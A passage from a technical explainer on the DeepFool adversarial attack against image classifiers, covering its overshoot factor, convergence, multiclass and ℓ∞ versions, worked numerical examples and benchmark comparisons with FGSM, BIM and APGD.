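|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | 4 | – |
| 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 0.68 | 0.447 |
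| 2 | (1.732, 0.509) | 0.038 | 0.113 |
| 3 | (1.7275, 0.5040) | 0.00013 | 0.007 |

After three steps, DeepFool's perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.566. The nearest point on the ellipse is (1.665, 0.554), at a distance of 0.558, so the perturbation is about 1.5% too long. The perturbed point has also not quite crossed the boundary.

### The overshoot factor

In exact arithmetic, the loop would never end on this example. The function f curves upwards in every direction, so its linear approximation always lies below it. Each step moves to a point where the approximation is zero but f is still slightly positive, so the steps get closer to the boundary without crossing it.

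Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that their method often converges to a point on the boundary, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. On the ellipse, this overshoot moves the end point to (1.722, 0.494), where f = −0.058, and the class changes. The perturbation now has length 0.577.

Their written algorithm applies the factor only after the loop ends, and the loop ends only when the class has changed, so the factor cannot help the image cross the boundary. Their released code, which CausalLearning has copied to GitHub, instead tests the class inside the loop, at the original image plus 1.02 times the running total of the steps. The Python version also takes the next gradient at that point and lengthens every step by 0.0001 for numerical stability. With these rules, the attack on the ellipse crosses the boundary at its third step, with a total length of 0.566.

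The released code's documentation describes the overshoot as a termination criterion that prevents vanishing updates, and Papernot and colleagues describe it the same way for CleverHans. The overshoot adds 2% to the length of every perturbation, even when the last step has already crossed the boundary by a wide margin.

The code also limits the number of steps to 50 in Python and 100 in MATLAB. If the attack reaches the limit without changing the class, the function still returns a perturbation. Anyone using the function to measure distances therefore has to compare the old and new labels, which it also returns.

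### Newton's method, and why the steps shrink

Newton's method solves an equation f(x) = 0 in one unknown by following the tangent to zero, which gives the update x − f(x)/f′(x). DeepFool does the same for one equation in thousands of unknowns. *A Newton-type Method for Non-smooth Under-determined Systems of Equations* (2025) explains that the solutions of the linearised equation form a surface, and the solver has to pick one point on it before repeating the step.

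The natural choice is the solution that needs the shortest ℓ2 step. *Simple Approximate Varieties for Sets of Empirical Points* (2010) describes this choice as the normal flow algorithm, a classical method, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues equate the two-class version of DeepFool with it. However, the normal flow algorithm continues until its steps are shorter than a small threshold, whereas DeepFool stops at the first change of class.

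The length of a DeepFool step is |f|/‖∇f‖. Near the boundary, f approaches zero while the gradient usually does not, so the steps shrink without any setting to control them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore also describe the method as gradient descent with an automatically adapted step size.

DeepFool's steps also don't depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying f by 10 multiplies its gradient by 10, so the step −f · ∇f/‖∇f‖² stays the same. Such rescaling can stall PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but it has no effect on DeepFool.

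How fast the steps shrink depends on how curved f is. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, bound each step by the square of the one before. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance and is never shorter than ζ. After a step of length s, the linear approximation is zero at the new point, so whatever remains of f there is approximation error, and this error is at most βs²/2. Dividing by the length of the gradient gives

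> next step ≤ (β/2ζ) · s²

On the ellipse, β is 8 and the gradient has length at least 5.3 at every point the attack visits, so the length of each step is at most about 0.75 times the square of the previous step's length. The second step can therefore be at most 0.151 long and the third at most 0.010. Their actual lengths are 0.113 and 0.007.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues derive from this inequality that DeepFool converges to a point on the boundary if it starts close enough to the boundary. Their exact condition compares a distance with a squared distance, so whether it holds depends on the scale of the pixel values, although DeepFool behaves the same on every scale. The inequality is more useful than the convergence result because it implies that the steps shrink if the first one is shorter than 2ζ/β and the attack stays in the region where the two constants hold.

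*Sparse solutions of optimal control via Newton method for under-determined systems* (2019) notes that Newton's method converges quadratically when it converges, but that the pure method always converges only locally. Far from a solution, users often prefer a damped version that takes only part of each step, whereas DeepFool always takes the full step.

Many image classifiers do not meet the smoothness condition. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, so networks built from them are piecewise linear, and their gradient jumps from one piece to the next. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out that a linear approximation of such a network is locally exact. If the nearest boundary lies in the same piece as the current point, one DeepFool step therefore lands exactly on it. Moosavi-Dezfooli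 and colleagues needed fewer than three steps in their experiments.

### More than two classes

With several classes, each other class k has a boundary with the original class o, where the logits f_k and f_o are equal. A perturbation fools the classifier as soon as it reaches any of these boundaries. The smallest fooling perturbation can therefore be found by finding the smallest perturbation that reaches each boundary, then taking the smallest of those. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that this holds for any continuous classifier.

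If the classifier is linear, the region of the original class is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and each of these smallest perturbations is a projection onto a flat surface. DeepFool treats a network as linear around the current point and does the following at every step:

1. For each rival k, compute the gap in logits, f_o − f_k, and the difference of the gradients, w_k = ∇f_k − ∇f_o.
2. Divide the gap by ‖w_k‖. The result is the estimated distance to the boundary with class k.
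3. Pick the class with the smallest estimated distance.
4. Move by (gap/‖w_k‖²) · w_k for that class.
5. Stop if the predicted class is no longer o.

The class with the second-highest logit does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose the original class has a logit of 6, class A has 5 and class B has 3. If w_A has length 2 and w_B has length 10, the boundary with A is 1/2 = 0.5 away and the boundary with B is 3/10 = 0.3 away. DeepFool therefore moves the input towards B, even though A has the higher logit.

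FGSM and BIM would push the input more towards A than towards B here. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which Croce and Hein write out, is a sum of the same differences w_k, each weighted by the probability of its class. A's logit is 2 higher than B's, so the weight on w_A is e² (about seven) times the weight on w_B. The gradient contains no estimate of the distance to either class's boundary.

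DeepFool recomputes all the distances at each step, so the nearest class can change between steps. It stops at any change of class, even to a class that the last step did not aim for. Papernot and colleagues therefore list DeepFool as an untargeted attack only. However, a targeted variant is easy to make by fixing the target class k in advance and stopping when the network predicts k. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) cites earlier work that used a single-step targeted version only to estimate distances to the boundary.

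If the network already misclassifies an image, DeepFool's original stopping rule can lead it to correct the mistake, because the nearest boundary may be the one with the true class. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, propose stopping when the prediction differs from the true class, which leaves such an image unchanged.

### Why DeepFool uses logits rather than probabilities

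Some descriptions of DeepFool, including those by Wiyatno and colleagues and Mickisch and colleagues, define f as the softmax probabilities. According to the documentation of the released code, users should remove the softmax layer because it can cause numerical instability. Another reason to remove it is that softmax can greatly change the estimated distance to the boundary, even though the boundary stays in the same place.

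If the logit gap between two classes is 5 and falls by exactly 1 per unit of distance, DeepFool using logits correctly estimates the distance to the boundary as 5. The gap in probabilities at the same point is 0.987 and falls by only about 0.013 per unit of distance. Dividing the gap by this rate gives an estimated distance of 74. The first step would be about fifteen times too long, and the attack would stop there because it had crossed the boundary.

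### One gradient per class

FGSM and BIM need only one gradient per step because the loss is a single number, while DeepFool needs the gradient of every logit. Brau and colleagues estimate that DeepFool takes 2CK forward and backward passes for C classes and K steps, with K about 3. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so one image takes about 6,000 passes.

The released code avoids most of this computation by considering only the ten classes with the highest logits at the original image, the predicted class and nine rivals. In the Python version, each step takes ten backward passes and one forward pass, and the set-up takes two more forward passes. An attack of three steps on ImageNet therefore takes 35 passes, compared with 20 for BIM with ten steps and 2 for FGSM.

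The shortcut changes nothing on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. On ImageNet it can miss the nearest boundary if that boundary is with a class outside the first ten. Such a class has a low logit, so its boundary is close only if its gradient difference is unusually large. The code also fixes the list at the start, so it doesn't add a class whose logit rises during the attack. The CleverHans version has a similar setting for the number of candidate classes.

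Brau and colleagues describe a way to make their own distance estimates with less computation, by treating the difference between the original class's score and that of the highest-scoring other class as the output of a two-class classifier. This needs only one gradient at a time, however many classes there are. In the example with classes A and B, however, the first gradient would lead towards A, whose boundary is farther away than B's.

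### The ℓ∞ version and the fixed-budget attacks on one example

To measure perturbations in another norm, DeepFool needs a different projection. As in the derivation of FGSM, changes of at most t per pixel value can shift a linear f by at most t‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Reaching the boundary therefore requires t = |f|/‖w‖₁, and for positive f the ℓ∞ step is

> δ = −(f/‖∇f‖₁) · sign(∇f)

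With several classes, the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool also divides each logit gap by ‖w_k‖₁ instead of ‖w_k‖ when it looks for the nearest boundary, so it can aim at a different class than the ℓ2 version. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give a general formula for ℓp norms that covers both.

DeepFool's ℓ∞ step is a sign vector, like the FGSM step, but its length comes from the estimated distance to the boundary. On the ellipse, the two attacks move in the same direction because with two classes the loss gradient is a multiple of −∇f. From the start at (2, 1), each attack reduces x₁ and x₂ equally, and only the size of the reduction differs between them.

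At the start, f is 4 and the absolute values of the gradient entries add up to 12, so the first ℓ∞ step is 4/12, or 0.333. The second step brings the total to 0.397 and the third to 0.400, to three decimals. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary is exactly 0.4, at the point (1.6, 0.6). DeepFool converges to this minimum in this case because the direction that is best at the start stays best all the way to the boundary.

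| Attack | Point reached | ℓ∞ size | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.25 | (1.75, 0.75) | 0.25 | 1.31 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| BIM, α = 0.15, after 3 steps | (1.55, 0.55) | 0.45 | −0.39 |
| BIM, α = 0.15, ε = 0.5, after 4 steps | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| DeepFool, 3 steps, before the overshoot | (1.600, 0.600) | 0.400 | 0.00003 |
| DeepFool, after the overshoot | (1.592, 0.592) | 0.408 | −0.06 |

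FGSM fails with a budget of 0.25 and uses a quarter more than necessary with a budget of 0.5. BIM moves in steps of 0.15, so it crosses the boundary at 0.45, and its fourth step is clipped to the limit of 0.5. If it stopped at the first change of class, it would still end 12.5% above the minimum. A smaller α would reduce that excess but need more steps.

DeepFool's result is only 2% above the minimum, all from the overshoot factor. But it is the weakest of the successful results by the standard of a fixed-budget attack, because f is barely below zero.

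### When the first step goes too far

DeepFool does worse when it starts inside the same ellipse. At the starting point (1, 0.5), f = −2, so the original class is now the negative one. The gradient is (2, 4), and the first ℓ2 step leads to (1.2, 0.9), where f = 0.68. The class has changed, so DeepFool stops with a perturbation of length 0.447, although 0.350 would have been enough.

The linear approximation overestimates the distance when the attack starts inside the boundary, because f rises faster and faster on the way out. It underestimates the distance when the attack starts outside, and later steps cover the remaining distance. DeepFool can't correct a step that is too long, because it stops as soon as the class changes.

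Almost all of the excess distance comes from the length of the step. The line from (1, 0.5) to (1.2, 0.9) crosses the ellipse at a distance of 0.353 from the start, less than 1% above the minimum. Newton's method would also have removed most of the excess, because it continues until f is zero. Its next step goes back to (1.172, 0.815), which is 0.359 from the start and still on the far side of the boundary.

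The error can be much larger where f is nearly flat. At (0.1, 0.05), close to the centre of the ellipse, f is −3.98 and its gradient has length 0.447. DeepFool therefore estimates that the boundary is 8.9 away and moves that far, although the actual distance is 0.95. In an image classifier, limits on pixel values would shorten such a step, but DeepFool itself has no mechanism for keeping the perturbation close to the minimum.

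Brau and colleagues explain that the starting distance matters because the gradient and the smallest perturbation are both perpendicular to the boundary at the nearest boundary point. If the image is close to the boundary, its gradient has nearly the same direction as the smallest perturbation, but further away the two can differ considerably. They prove error bounds for their own line-search methods when the image is within a certain distance of the boundary, and that distance depends on the classifier's first and second derivatives. They know of no bound on DeepFool's error at an individual image, and its stopping rule guarantees only that the final perturbation changes the class.

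### Later steps ignore the original image

DeepFool is greedy. It always takes the shortest step from the current point to the approximate boundary, but these steps may not lead to the boundary point nearest to the original image. Croce and Hein write that DeepFool "has no incentive" to find a solution close to where it started.

The second step of the run from (2, 1), for example, starts at (1.8, 0.6), where the approximate boundary is the line 3.6x₁ + 4.8x₂ = 8.68. DeepFool moves to the point on this line nearest to (1.8, 0.6), which is (1.732, 0.509), at a distance of 0.559 from the original input. The point on the line nearest to the original input is (1.668, 0.557), at a distance of 0.553, and it is very close to the true nearest point on the ellipse, (1.665, 0.554). DeepFool has already computed everything needed to find this point on the line, but its formula uses only the current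 point.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues turn this into two tests. A minimal perturbation must end on the boundary and be perpendicular to it there. DeepFool's perturbation from (2, 1) ends almost exactly on the boundary but is about 12 degrees off perpendicular. Its perturbation from (1, 0.5) ends clearly off the boundary.

They tested the first condition on a real network, ResNet-18, by scaling down DeepFool's perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and checking whether the smaller perturbations still fooled the network. If the original perturbations were minimal, the share of fooled images would drop sharply as soon as the scale fell below 1, but it did so only near 0.9. The overshoot factor accounts for just two percentage points of this gap, so many of the perturbations had gone well past the boundary.

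For the second condition, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the point where the perturbation ends. The cosine is 1 if the two are parallel. It averaged 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but 0.14 (an angle of 82 degrees) for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for the larger WRN-28-10. These end points lie beyond the boundary, where the gradient may differ from the gradient at the boundary. But the cosines still did not cluster around 1 when the researchers first scaled the perturbations back to the boundary.

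A perturbation that passes both tests may still not be minimal, because another part of the boundary, or the boundary with another class, may be closer in a direction that the attack never explored. DeepFool follows a single path from the original image and has no random restarts. Mickisch and colleagues used it to track how the boundary moves during training. When DeepFool found no small adversarial perturbation for an image, they added Gaussian noise to the image and ran the attack again, repeating this until it succeeded.

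### Pixel limits

The projection formula ignores the valid range of pixel values. As Croce and Hein describe it, DeepFool projects onto the approximate boundary and then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping removes part of the movement, and DeepFool does not compensate for this within that step.

For the linear classifier f = x₁ + x₂ − 0.6, the input (0.1, 0.9) gives f = 0.4. The projection lowers both values by 0.2, to (−0.1, 0.7). Clipping x₁ to its lower limit of 0 gives (0, 0.7), where f = 0.1 and the class has not changed. The next step again lowers both values equally, but x₁ is already at its limit, so clipping cancels half of the movement. Each further step therefore halves the remaining distance. If the attack tests the class at 1.02 times the total perturbation so far, it takes six steps to cross this linear boundary. A projection that respected the limits would reach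 (0, 0.6) in one step.

Implementations handle the pixel limits differently. The CleverHans version takes a minimum and a maximum pixel value as settings. The released Python function does no clipping, and the accompanying demonstration clips only when it converts the result into a picture. Clipping at that stage would make the perturbation in the example above fail, because it would move the end point from (−0.104, 0.696) to (0, 0.696), where f is still positive. Without pixel limits, DeepFool can therefore report the distance to an input that no image file could contain. Brau and colleagues also leave the limits out of their analysis, and note that the exact minimum distance without them is a lower bound on the minimum with them. DeepFool does not find the exact minimum, so its unclipped distances are not guaranteed to be lower bounds.

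## How the two kinds of attack compare in measured size, success and cost

Published comparisons rank DeepFool and FGSM differently. In the 2015 paper that introduced DeepFool, its perturbations were several times smaller than FGSM's. In AttackBench, a later benchmark that searches for a separate FGSM perturbation size for each image, FGSM does better than DeepFool in the ℓ∞ norm, and BIM does much better than both.

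### The 2015 experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two networks each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they divided the ℓ2 length of the perturbation by the ℓ2 length of the image, and averaged this ratio over all the images. FGSM needs a perturbation size ε set in advance, so for each network they used the smallest ε at which 90% of the perturbed images were misclassified.

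| Network | DeepFool, size | FGSM, size | FGSM ÷ DeepFool | DeepFool, time | FGSM, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5 | 110 ms | 20 ms |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 | 50 ms | 10 ms |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5 | 1,100 ms | 180 ms |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4 | 220 ms | 50 ms |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 | 510 ms | 50 ms |
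| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 | 800 ms | 80 ms |

The times are for one image, measured on a laptop for the four smaller networks and on a graphics card for the ImageNet networks. DeepFool took four to six times as long as FGSM on the smaller networks and about ten times as long on the ImageNet networks.

On LeNet with MNIST, the average FGSM perturbation had the same ℓ2 norm as the image. Images of handwritten digits have a small ℓ2 norm because they are mostly empty background, but FGSM can change the background pixels as much as the digit's pixels.

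DeepFool's perturbations for ImageNet networks are also small compared with the images themselves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that a perturbation 1,000 times smaller than the image is enough to fool these networks. Their averages correspond to perturbations about 370 times smaller than the image for CaffeNet and 530 times smaller for GoogLeNet, so the typical perturbation is larger than they claim.

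The DeepFool paper also tests the original 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues, which looks for a minimal perturbation by solving a series of optimisation problems. This comparison is more even because both attacks have the same aim. DeepFool produced slightly smaller perturbations on all four small networks (for example, 0.023 against 0.024 on Network in Network) and was at least 30 times faster. The older attack took more than 50 seconds per image on Network in Network, and the paper gives no ImageNet results for it.

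For the four small networks, the paper also reports relative ℓ∞ sizes, using the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool. The relative size is the largest change to any pixel value divided by the largest pixel value in the image.

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | FGSM ÷ DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 3.0 |
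| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 1.9 |

DeepFool's perturbations are still smaller than FGSM's when measured in the ℓ∞ norm, but only by a factor of about two to three. There are no ℓ∞ figures for the ImageNet networks, where the ℓ2 gap was largest.

### How a shared ε inflates FGSM's average

FGSM had to use the same ε on every image, while DeepFool could use a different size for each. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that FGSM fools a network on ten images once ε reaches these values, in pixel levels:

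> 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 14

FGSM needs ε = 10 to fool the network on nine of the ten images. It then changes every image by 10 levels, including the one that needed only 1, so the average perturbation size is 10. If each image had its own ε, the average would be 5 and the attack would succeed on all ten. Each image's perturbation has the same direction in both cases, so the shared ε alone doubles the average.

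A factor of two is about as large as the whole ℓ∞ gap on the CIFAR-10 LeNet. The paper doesn't report how much ε varied between images, so we cannot tell how much of the real gap has this cause. The 90% rule also favours FGSM, though by less, because the hardest image in the example counts as 10 even though FGSM fails on it at that size and would need 14.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain that they had no general rule for choosing ε. They could not require FGSM to succeed on every image, because on some datasets it failed on some images even when ε was very large. Choosing a separate ε for each image would not remove this weakness.

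### Measuring an ℓ∞ attack in the ℓ2 norm

FGSM is designed for the ℓ∞ norm, so an ℓ2 comparison puts it at a disadvantage even if every image has the right ε. The size of this disadvantage is easy to calculate for a linear classifier with n inputs, weights w and score f. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary, as in the previous section, has size |f|/‖w‖₁ in ℓ∞ and |f|/‖w‖ in ℓ2. An FGSM perturbation of the first size has an ℓ2 length of √n · |f|/‖w‖₁. The ratio of this length to the shortest one is

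> √n · ‖w‖ / ‖w‖₁

If all the weights have the same magnitude, the ratio is 1 and FGSM has no disadvantage. If a tenth of the weights are equally large and the rest are almost zero, the ratio is √10, or about 3.2. If only one weight in a hundred is large, the ratio is 10.

The class of a large photograph may depend mainly on a small part of the picture, so this effect could account for some of the 25-fold gap on GoogLeNet. On the four small networks, switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ reduced the gap by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3.

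The 2015 experiments also can't show how much DeepFool gains from its step length and stopping rule, because they include no attack that recomputes its gradient but keeps a constant step size. Kurakin and colleagues published BIM, an attack of this kind, a year later.

### Searching for the smallest ε that works

The ε search from the first section finds a separate budget for each image by doubling, halving and bisection. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues started the search at ε = 1/255 for ℓ∞ and ε = 1 for ℓ2.

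The ellipse from the previous section shows what the search does for FGSM. The attack starts at (2, 1), and the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary is 0.4. Starting the search at ε = 0.25 gives:

| Run | ε | f at the end point | Class changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.31 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.75 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.20 | No |
| 4 | 0.4375 | −0.29 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.40625 | −0.05 | Yes |

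After five runs, FGSM has a perturbation of size 0.406, slightly smaller than DeepFool's 0.408 after the overshoot. This search over ε finds the distance to the boundary by trial and error. It takes little computation because the gradient at the original image is the same for every ε, so one backward pass is enough. Each further value of ε needs only a forward pass to check the class.

The search can correct the length of an FGSM perturbation but not its direction, so no search would have helped in the earlier two-input example where FGSM failed at every ε. BIM, however, follows a different path when ε changes, because clipping and, in many implementations, the step length depend on ε.

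### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench puts fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks on one scale by comparing the smallest perturbation that each finds for each image. For every image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark. These best distances give a robustness curve, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. If a is the accuracy on unaltered images, A the area under one attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* the area under the best curve, the attack's optimality score is

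> (a · ε₀ − A) / (a · ε₀ − A*)

A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known perturbation on every image, and zero means it found no perturbation smaller than ε₀.

The score can also be calculated without drawing curves. Each image that the network classifies correctly contributes ε₀ minus the attack's distance, or zero if the result is negative. The score is the sum of these contributions divided by the same sum for the best distances. The five images A to E from the first section had minimal distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5, and the attack found 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 2.2. If the minimal distances were also the best known ones, ε₀ would be 1.5. The attack's total would be 1.2 + 1.1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0 = 3.6 and the best total 4.0, for a score of 90%.

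One very robust image can raise every attack's score. If image E had a minimal distance of 15 instead of 1.5, and the attack still found no smaller perturbation for E, the same errors on the other four images would give a score of 99.3%. Small differences in score near the top of the scale can therefore correspond to larger differences in perturbation size.

Scionis and colleagues point out that the score also depends on which attacks are in the benchmark. If all the attacks miss a smaller perturbation, the best of them still gets a high score.

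Cinà and colleagues ran 102 attack implementations, taken from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, including all the runs of the ε search. All the implementations used their default settings, apart from a few changes needed to fit this limit. The benchmark counts the passes itself and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can make no further progress.

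AttackBench also saves the best perturbation an attack finds, even if the attack later returns a worse one. If BIM crosses the boundary at the third step and continues, the benchmark can still use the perturbation from that step. This removes much of the penalty that Feinman and colleagues measured for running BIM to its last step, so AttackBench doesn't test BIM's original stopping rule.

### Results on CIFAR-10

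The CIFAR-10 tests used all 10,000 test images and five networks. One network has no defence, one comes from a training method that allows robustness proofs, and two come from different forms of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The fifth has a defence that obscures its gradients. These are the ℓ∞ scores in per cent, with the average number of passes per image:

| Attack | No defence | Provable training | Adversarial training, calibrated | Obscured gradients | Adversarial training, extra data | Average | Forward + backward passes |
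|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with search | 56.2 | 84.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 40 + 20 |
| DeepFool | 67.0 | 79.5 | 27.0 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 46.8 | 129 + 128 |
| BIM with search | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 | 94.6 | 999 + 989 |
| APGD, targeted version, with search | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 629 + 584 |

The targeted version of APGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. The ordinary version scores almost the same, 97.5%.

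DeepFool is 11 points ahead of FGSM on the undefended network, which is closest to those in the 2015 experiments. Its average is lower than FGSM's mainly because of two other networks. On the one with obscured gradients, DeepFool changed the class 92% of the time, but its perturbations were so large that it scored only 0.9%. Without that network, DeepFool would average 58.3% and FGSM 65.7%.

DeepFool's step length is a likely cause of the failure. If the gradients near an image are misleadingly small, DeepFool takes a very large step, as it did near the centre of the ellipse, and then stops. The step lengths of FGSM and BIM cannot grow in this way.

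Results for Croce and Hein's fast adaptive boundary attack support this explanation. The attack also derives its steps from linear approximations of the boundary, and its original code scored 97.7% on the undefended network but 0.8% on the one with obscured gradients. Cinà and colleagues note that nearly all the highest-scoring attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its size no longer determines the step length.

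In the ℓ2 norm, DeepFool averages 40.6%, slightly ahead of FGSM's ℓ2 counterpart at 37.9%. Excluding the network with obscured gradients widens the gap to about 13 points. Averaged over the individual networks, BIM scores 88.3% in ℓ2 and APGD scores 92.9%.

The benchmark therefore supports a weaker version of the 2015 result. DeepFool finds smaller perturbations than a one-step attack on an undefended network, even when the one-step attack uses the best ε for each image. But the advantage is modest and does not hold on every kind of network. For ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues list only the five highest-scoring attacks for each norm. Neither FGSM nor DeepFool is among them, so AttackBench has no figure to compare with the 25-fold gap on GoogLeNet.

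### Why BIM with a search does better than DeepFool

FGSM and BIM use the same search in AttackBench, but BIM scores about 32 points higher in ℓ∞. BIM differs mainly in computing many gradients along its path, so most of the gain must come from finding better directions. APGD, which uses shrinking steps and momentum, scores only about three points higher than BIM.

Cinà and colleagues emphasise that none of the top-ranked attacks uses a constant step length. Shrinking steps help an attack avoid the cycles that can trap PGD. But BIM's high score shows that an attack can get most of the benefit with a constant step within each run, at least if a search can change ε between runs.

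DeepFool's steps also shrink and use fresh gradients, so neither of these can explain its lower score. However, DeepFool stops at its first success and has no way to improve on it. When BIM succeeds at one ε, the search tries a smaller one, and the new run may find a different, shorter path across the boundary.

However, BIM used about 21 times as many passes per image as DeepFool on the undefended network in ℓ∞ (1,990 compared with 95). Cinà and colleagues do not report how well BIM does with 95 passes, which would allow fewer than five steps for each of the ten runs in its search. DeepFool could still be the better choice when computation is limited.

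DeepFool appears to take about as long as FGSM when the search for ε is counted. The 2015 times for FGSM covered only a single attack with a known ε. In AttackBench, which includes the search, FGSM's ℓ2 counterpart took 28 to 32 seconds on the undefended network, depending on the library, and the Foolbox version of DeepFool took 21 seconds. The original DeepFool code took 33 seconds and failed on 3.7% of the images, but it used only 4 forward and 24 backward passes per image, compared with roughly 60 passes for FGSM's counterpart.

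### The same attack in different libraries

An attack's score can depend more on the code than on the method. In ℓ2, the Foolbox version of BIM averages 88.3%, but the version in the ART library scores 22.6%, lower than any one-step attack. This 66-point difference is larger than the gap between any two methods in the table above.

DeepFool's results also vary by implementation. On the undefended network, its ℓ2 score is 67.2% with both the original code and Foolbox, but 47.9% with ART. The ART version used all 2,000 passes on average and still failed on 22% of the images.

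Cinà and colleagues explain some of the differences between implementations of the same attack. The ART version of APGD starts from five random points by default, while the original starts from one, so it uses more of its passes at each ε and has fewer left for trying smaller values. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values, the ART version scored 26% and the original 90.9%. Cinà and colleagues cite this difference as a warning against using library code without checking it. For APGD on ImageNet in ℓ∞, the original code scored 39.1% with the cross-entropy loss, and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97% with the difference of logits ratio loss.

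Anyone who claims that DeepFool is better or worse than BIM therefore needs to specify the implementation and settings. The scores in the table come from the Foolbox implementations of both attacks.

### Comparative studies of 2025 and 2026

Many newer studies run both kinds of attack, but few match their sizes. Zarras (2025), in *Testing the limits*, compared FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and another minimum-norm attack on five networks and three datasets, using the ART library and repeating each test five times. The MNIST results for four of the networks show how much the ranking varies:

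| Network | Accuracy without attack | Drop under FGSM | Drop under PGD | Drop under DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 91% | 11 points | 1 point | 93 points |
| VGG11 | 96% | 4 points | 15 points | 93 points |
| Fully connected | 92% | 68 points | 33 points | 91 points |
| Simple convolutional network | 96% | 84 points | 86 points | 72 points |

Zarras concludes that DeepFool was the most damaging attack overall, but that its changes were easier to see. The first result is hard to interpret because FGSM and PGD were limited to a fixed perturbation size, while DeepFool had no limit. An attack that continues until the class changes should, if it works properly, reduce accuracy to nearly zero on even a robust network. The study doesn't report perturbation sizes, which would show how much larger DeepFool's changes were.

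Several of the figures also suggest problems with the set-up. The reported drop of 93 points for LeNet is impossible because it is larger than the network's accuracy without an attack. PGD did less damage than FGSM on two of these networks, although repeated steps with the same ε normally do at least as much. On the simple convolutional network, DeepFool left about 24% of the images correctly classified. Its overshoot factor was one part in a million instead of the usual 2%, so some perturbed images may have ended almost exactly on the boundary without crossing it.

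On CIFAR-10, one of the networks, MobileNetV2, had an accuracy of only 18% before any attack, so an attack could lower it by at most 18 percentage points. Zarras acknowledges that the attacks' settings were fixed rather than tuned for each network. In PeerJ's *Review History*, a reviewer of the first version called the statistical evaluation "superficial".

Research on defences often mixes the two kinds of attack in a similar way. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) tests a method for detecting attacked images. It sets ε = 8/255 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, with steps of ε/4 for the two iterative attacks, and leaves DeepFool at its original settings. This is reasonable for testing a detector on a variety of attacks, but if one kind is easier to detect, the reason may be the size of the perturbations rather than how the attack made them.

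*An enhanced ensemble defense framework for boosting adversarial robustness* concerns network intrusion detection systems. It gives FGSM a budget of 0.2 but BIM and PGD a budget of 0.3 and 100 steps. If BIM did more damage than FGSM, the larger budget could be responsible. For DeepFool, the study lists a "perturbation strength" of one in a million. This is probably the overshoot factor, since DeepFool has no budget and Zarras used the same value for that setting. A reader who mistook it for a budget would think DeepFool's perturbations were hundreds of thousands of times smaller than FGSM's.

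Success rates from separate experiments are also hard to compare. *Tailoring adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for targeted class manipulation* reports that a targeted variant of DeepFool succeeded on 97% of images on the Inception v3 network, compared with 66% for targeted FGSM. The 66% comes from the paper that introduced targeted FGSM, so the two experiments may have used different images and target classes. Comparisons of success rates between DeepFool and FGSM are also not very informative unless both attacks have the same size limit.

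## Continuing after the boundary is crossed: how later attacks shrink the perturbation

DeepFool stops at the first change of class, even if its last step went well past the decision boundary. Later attacks use more passes through the network to shorten a perturbation that already changes the class. Some only move the altered image back towards the original, while others also correct the direction of the perturbation.

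### Searching back along the line

Once an attack succeeds, the original and altered images lie on different sides of the boundary, so the straight line between them crosses it. Bisection finds the crossing by testing the midpoint, keeping the half whose ends have different classes, and repeating. Each test needs one forward pass and no gradient.

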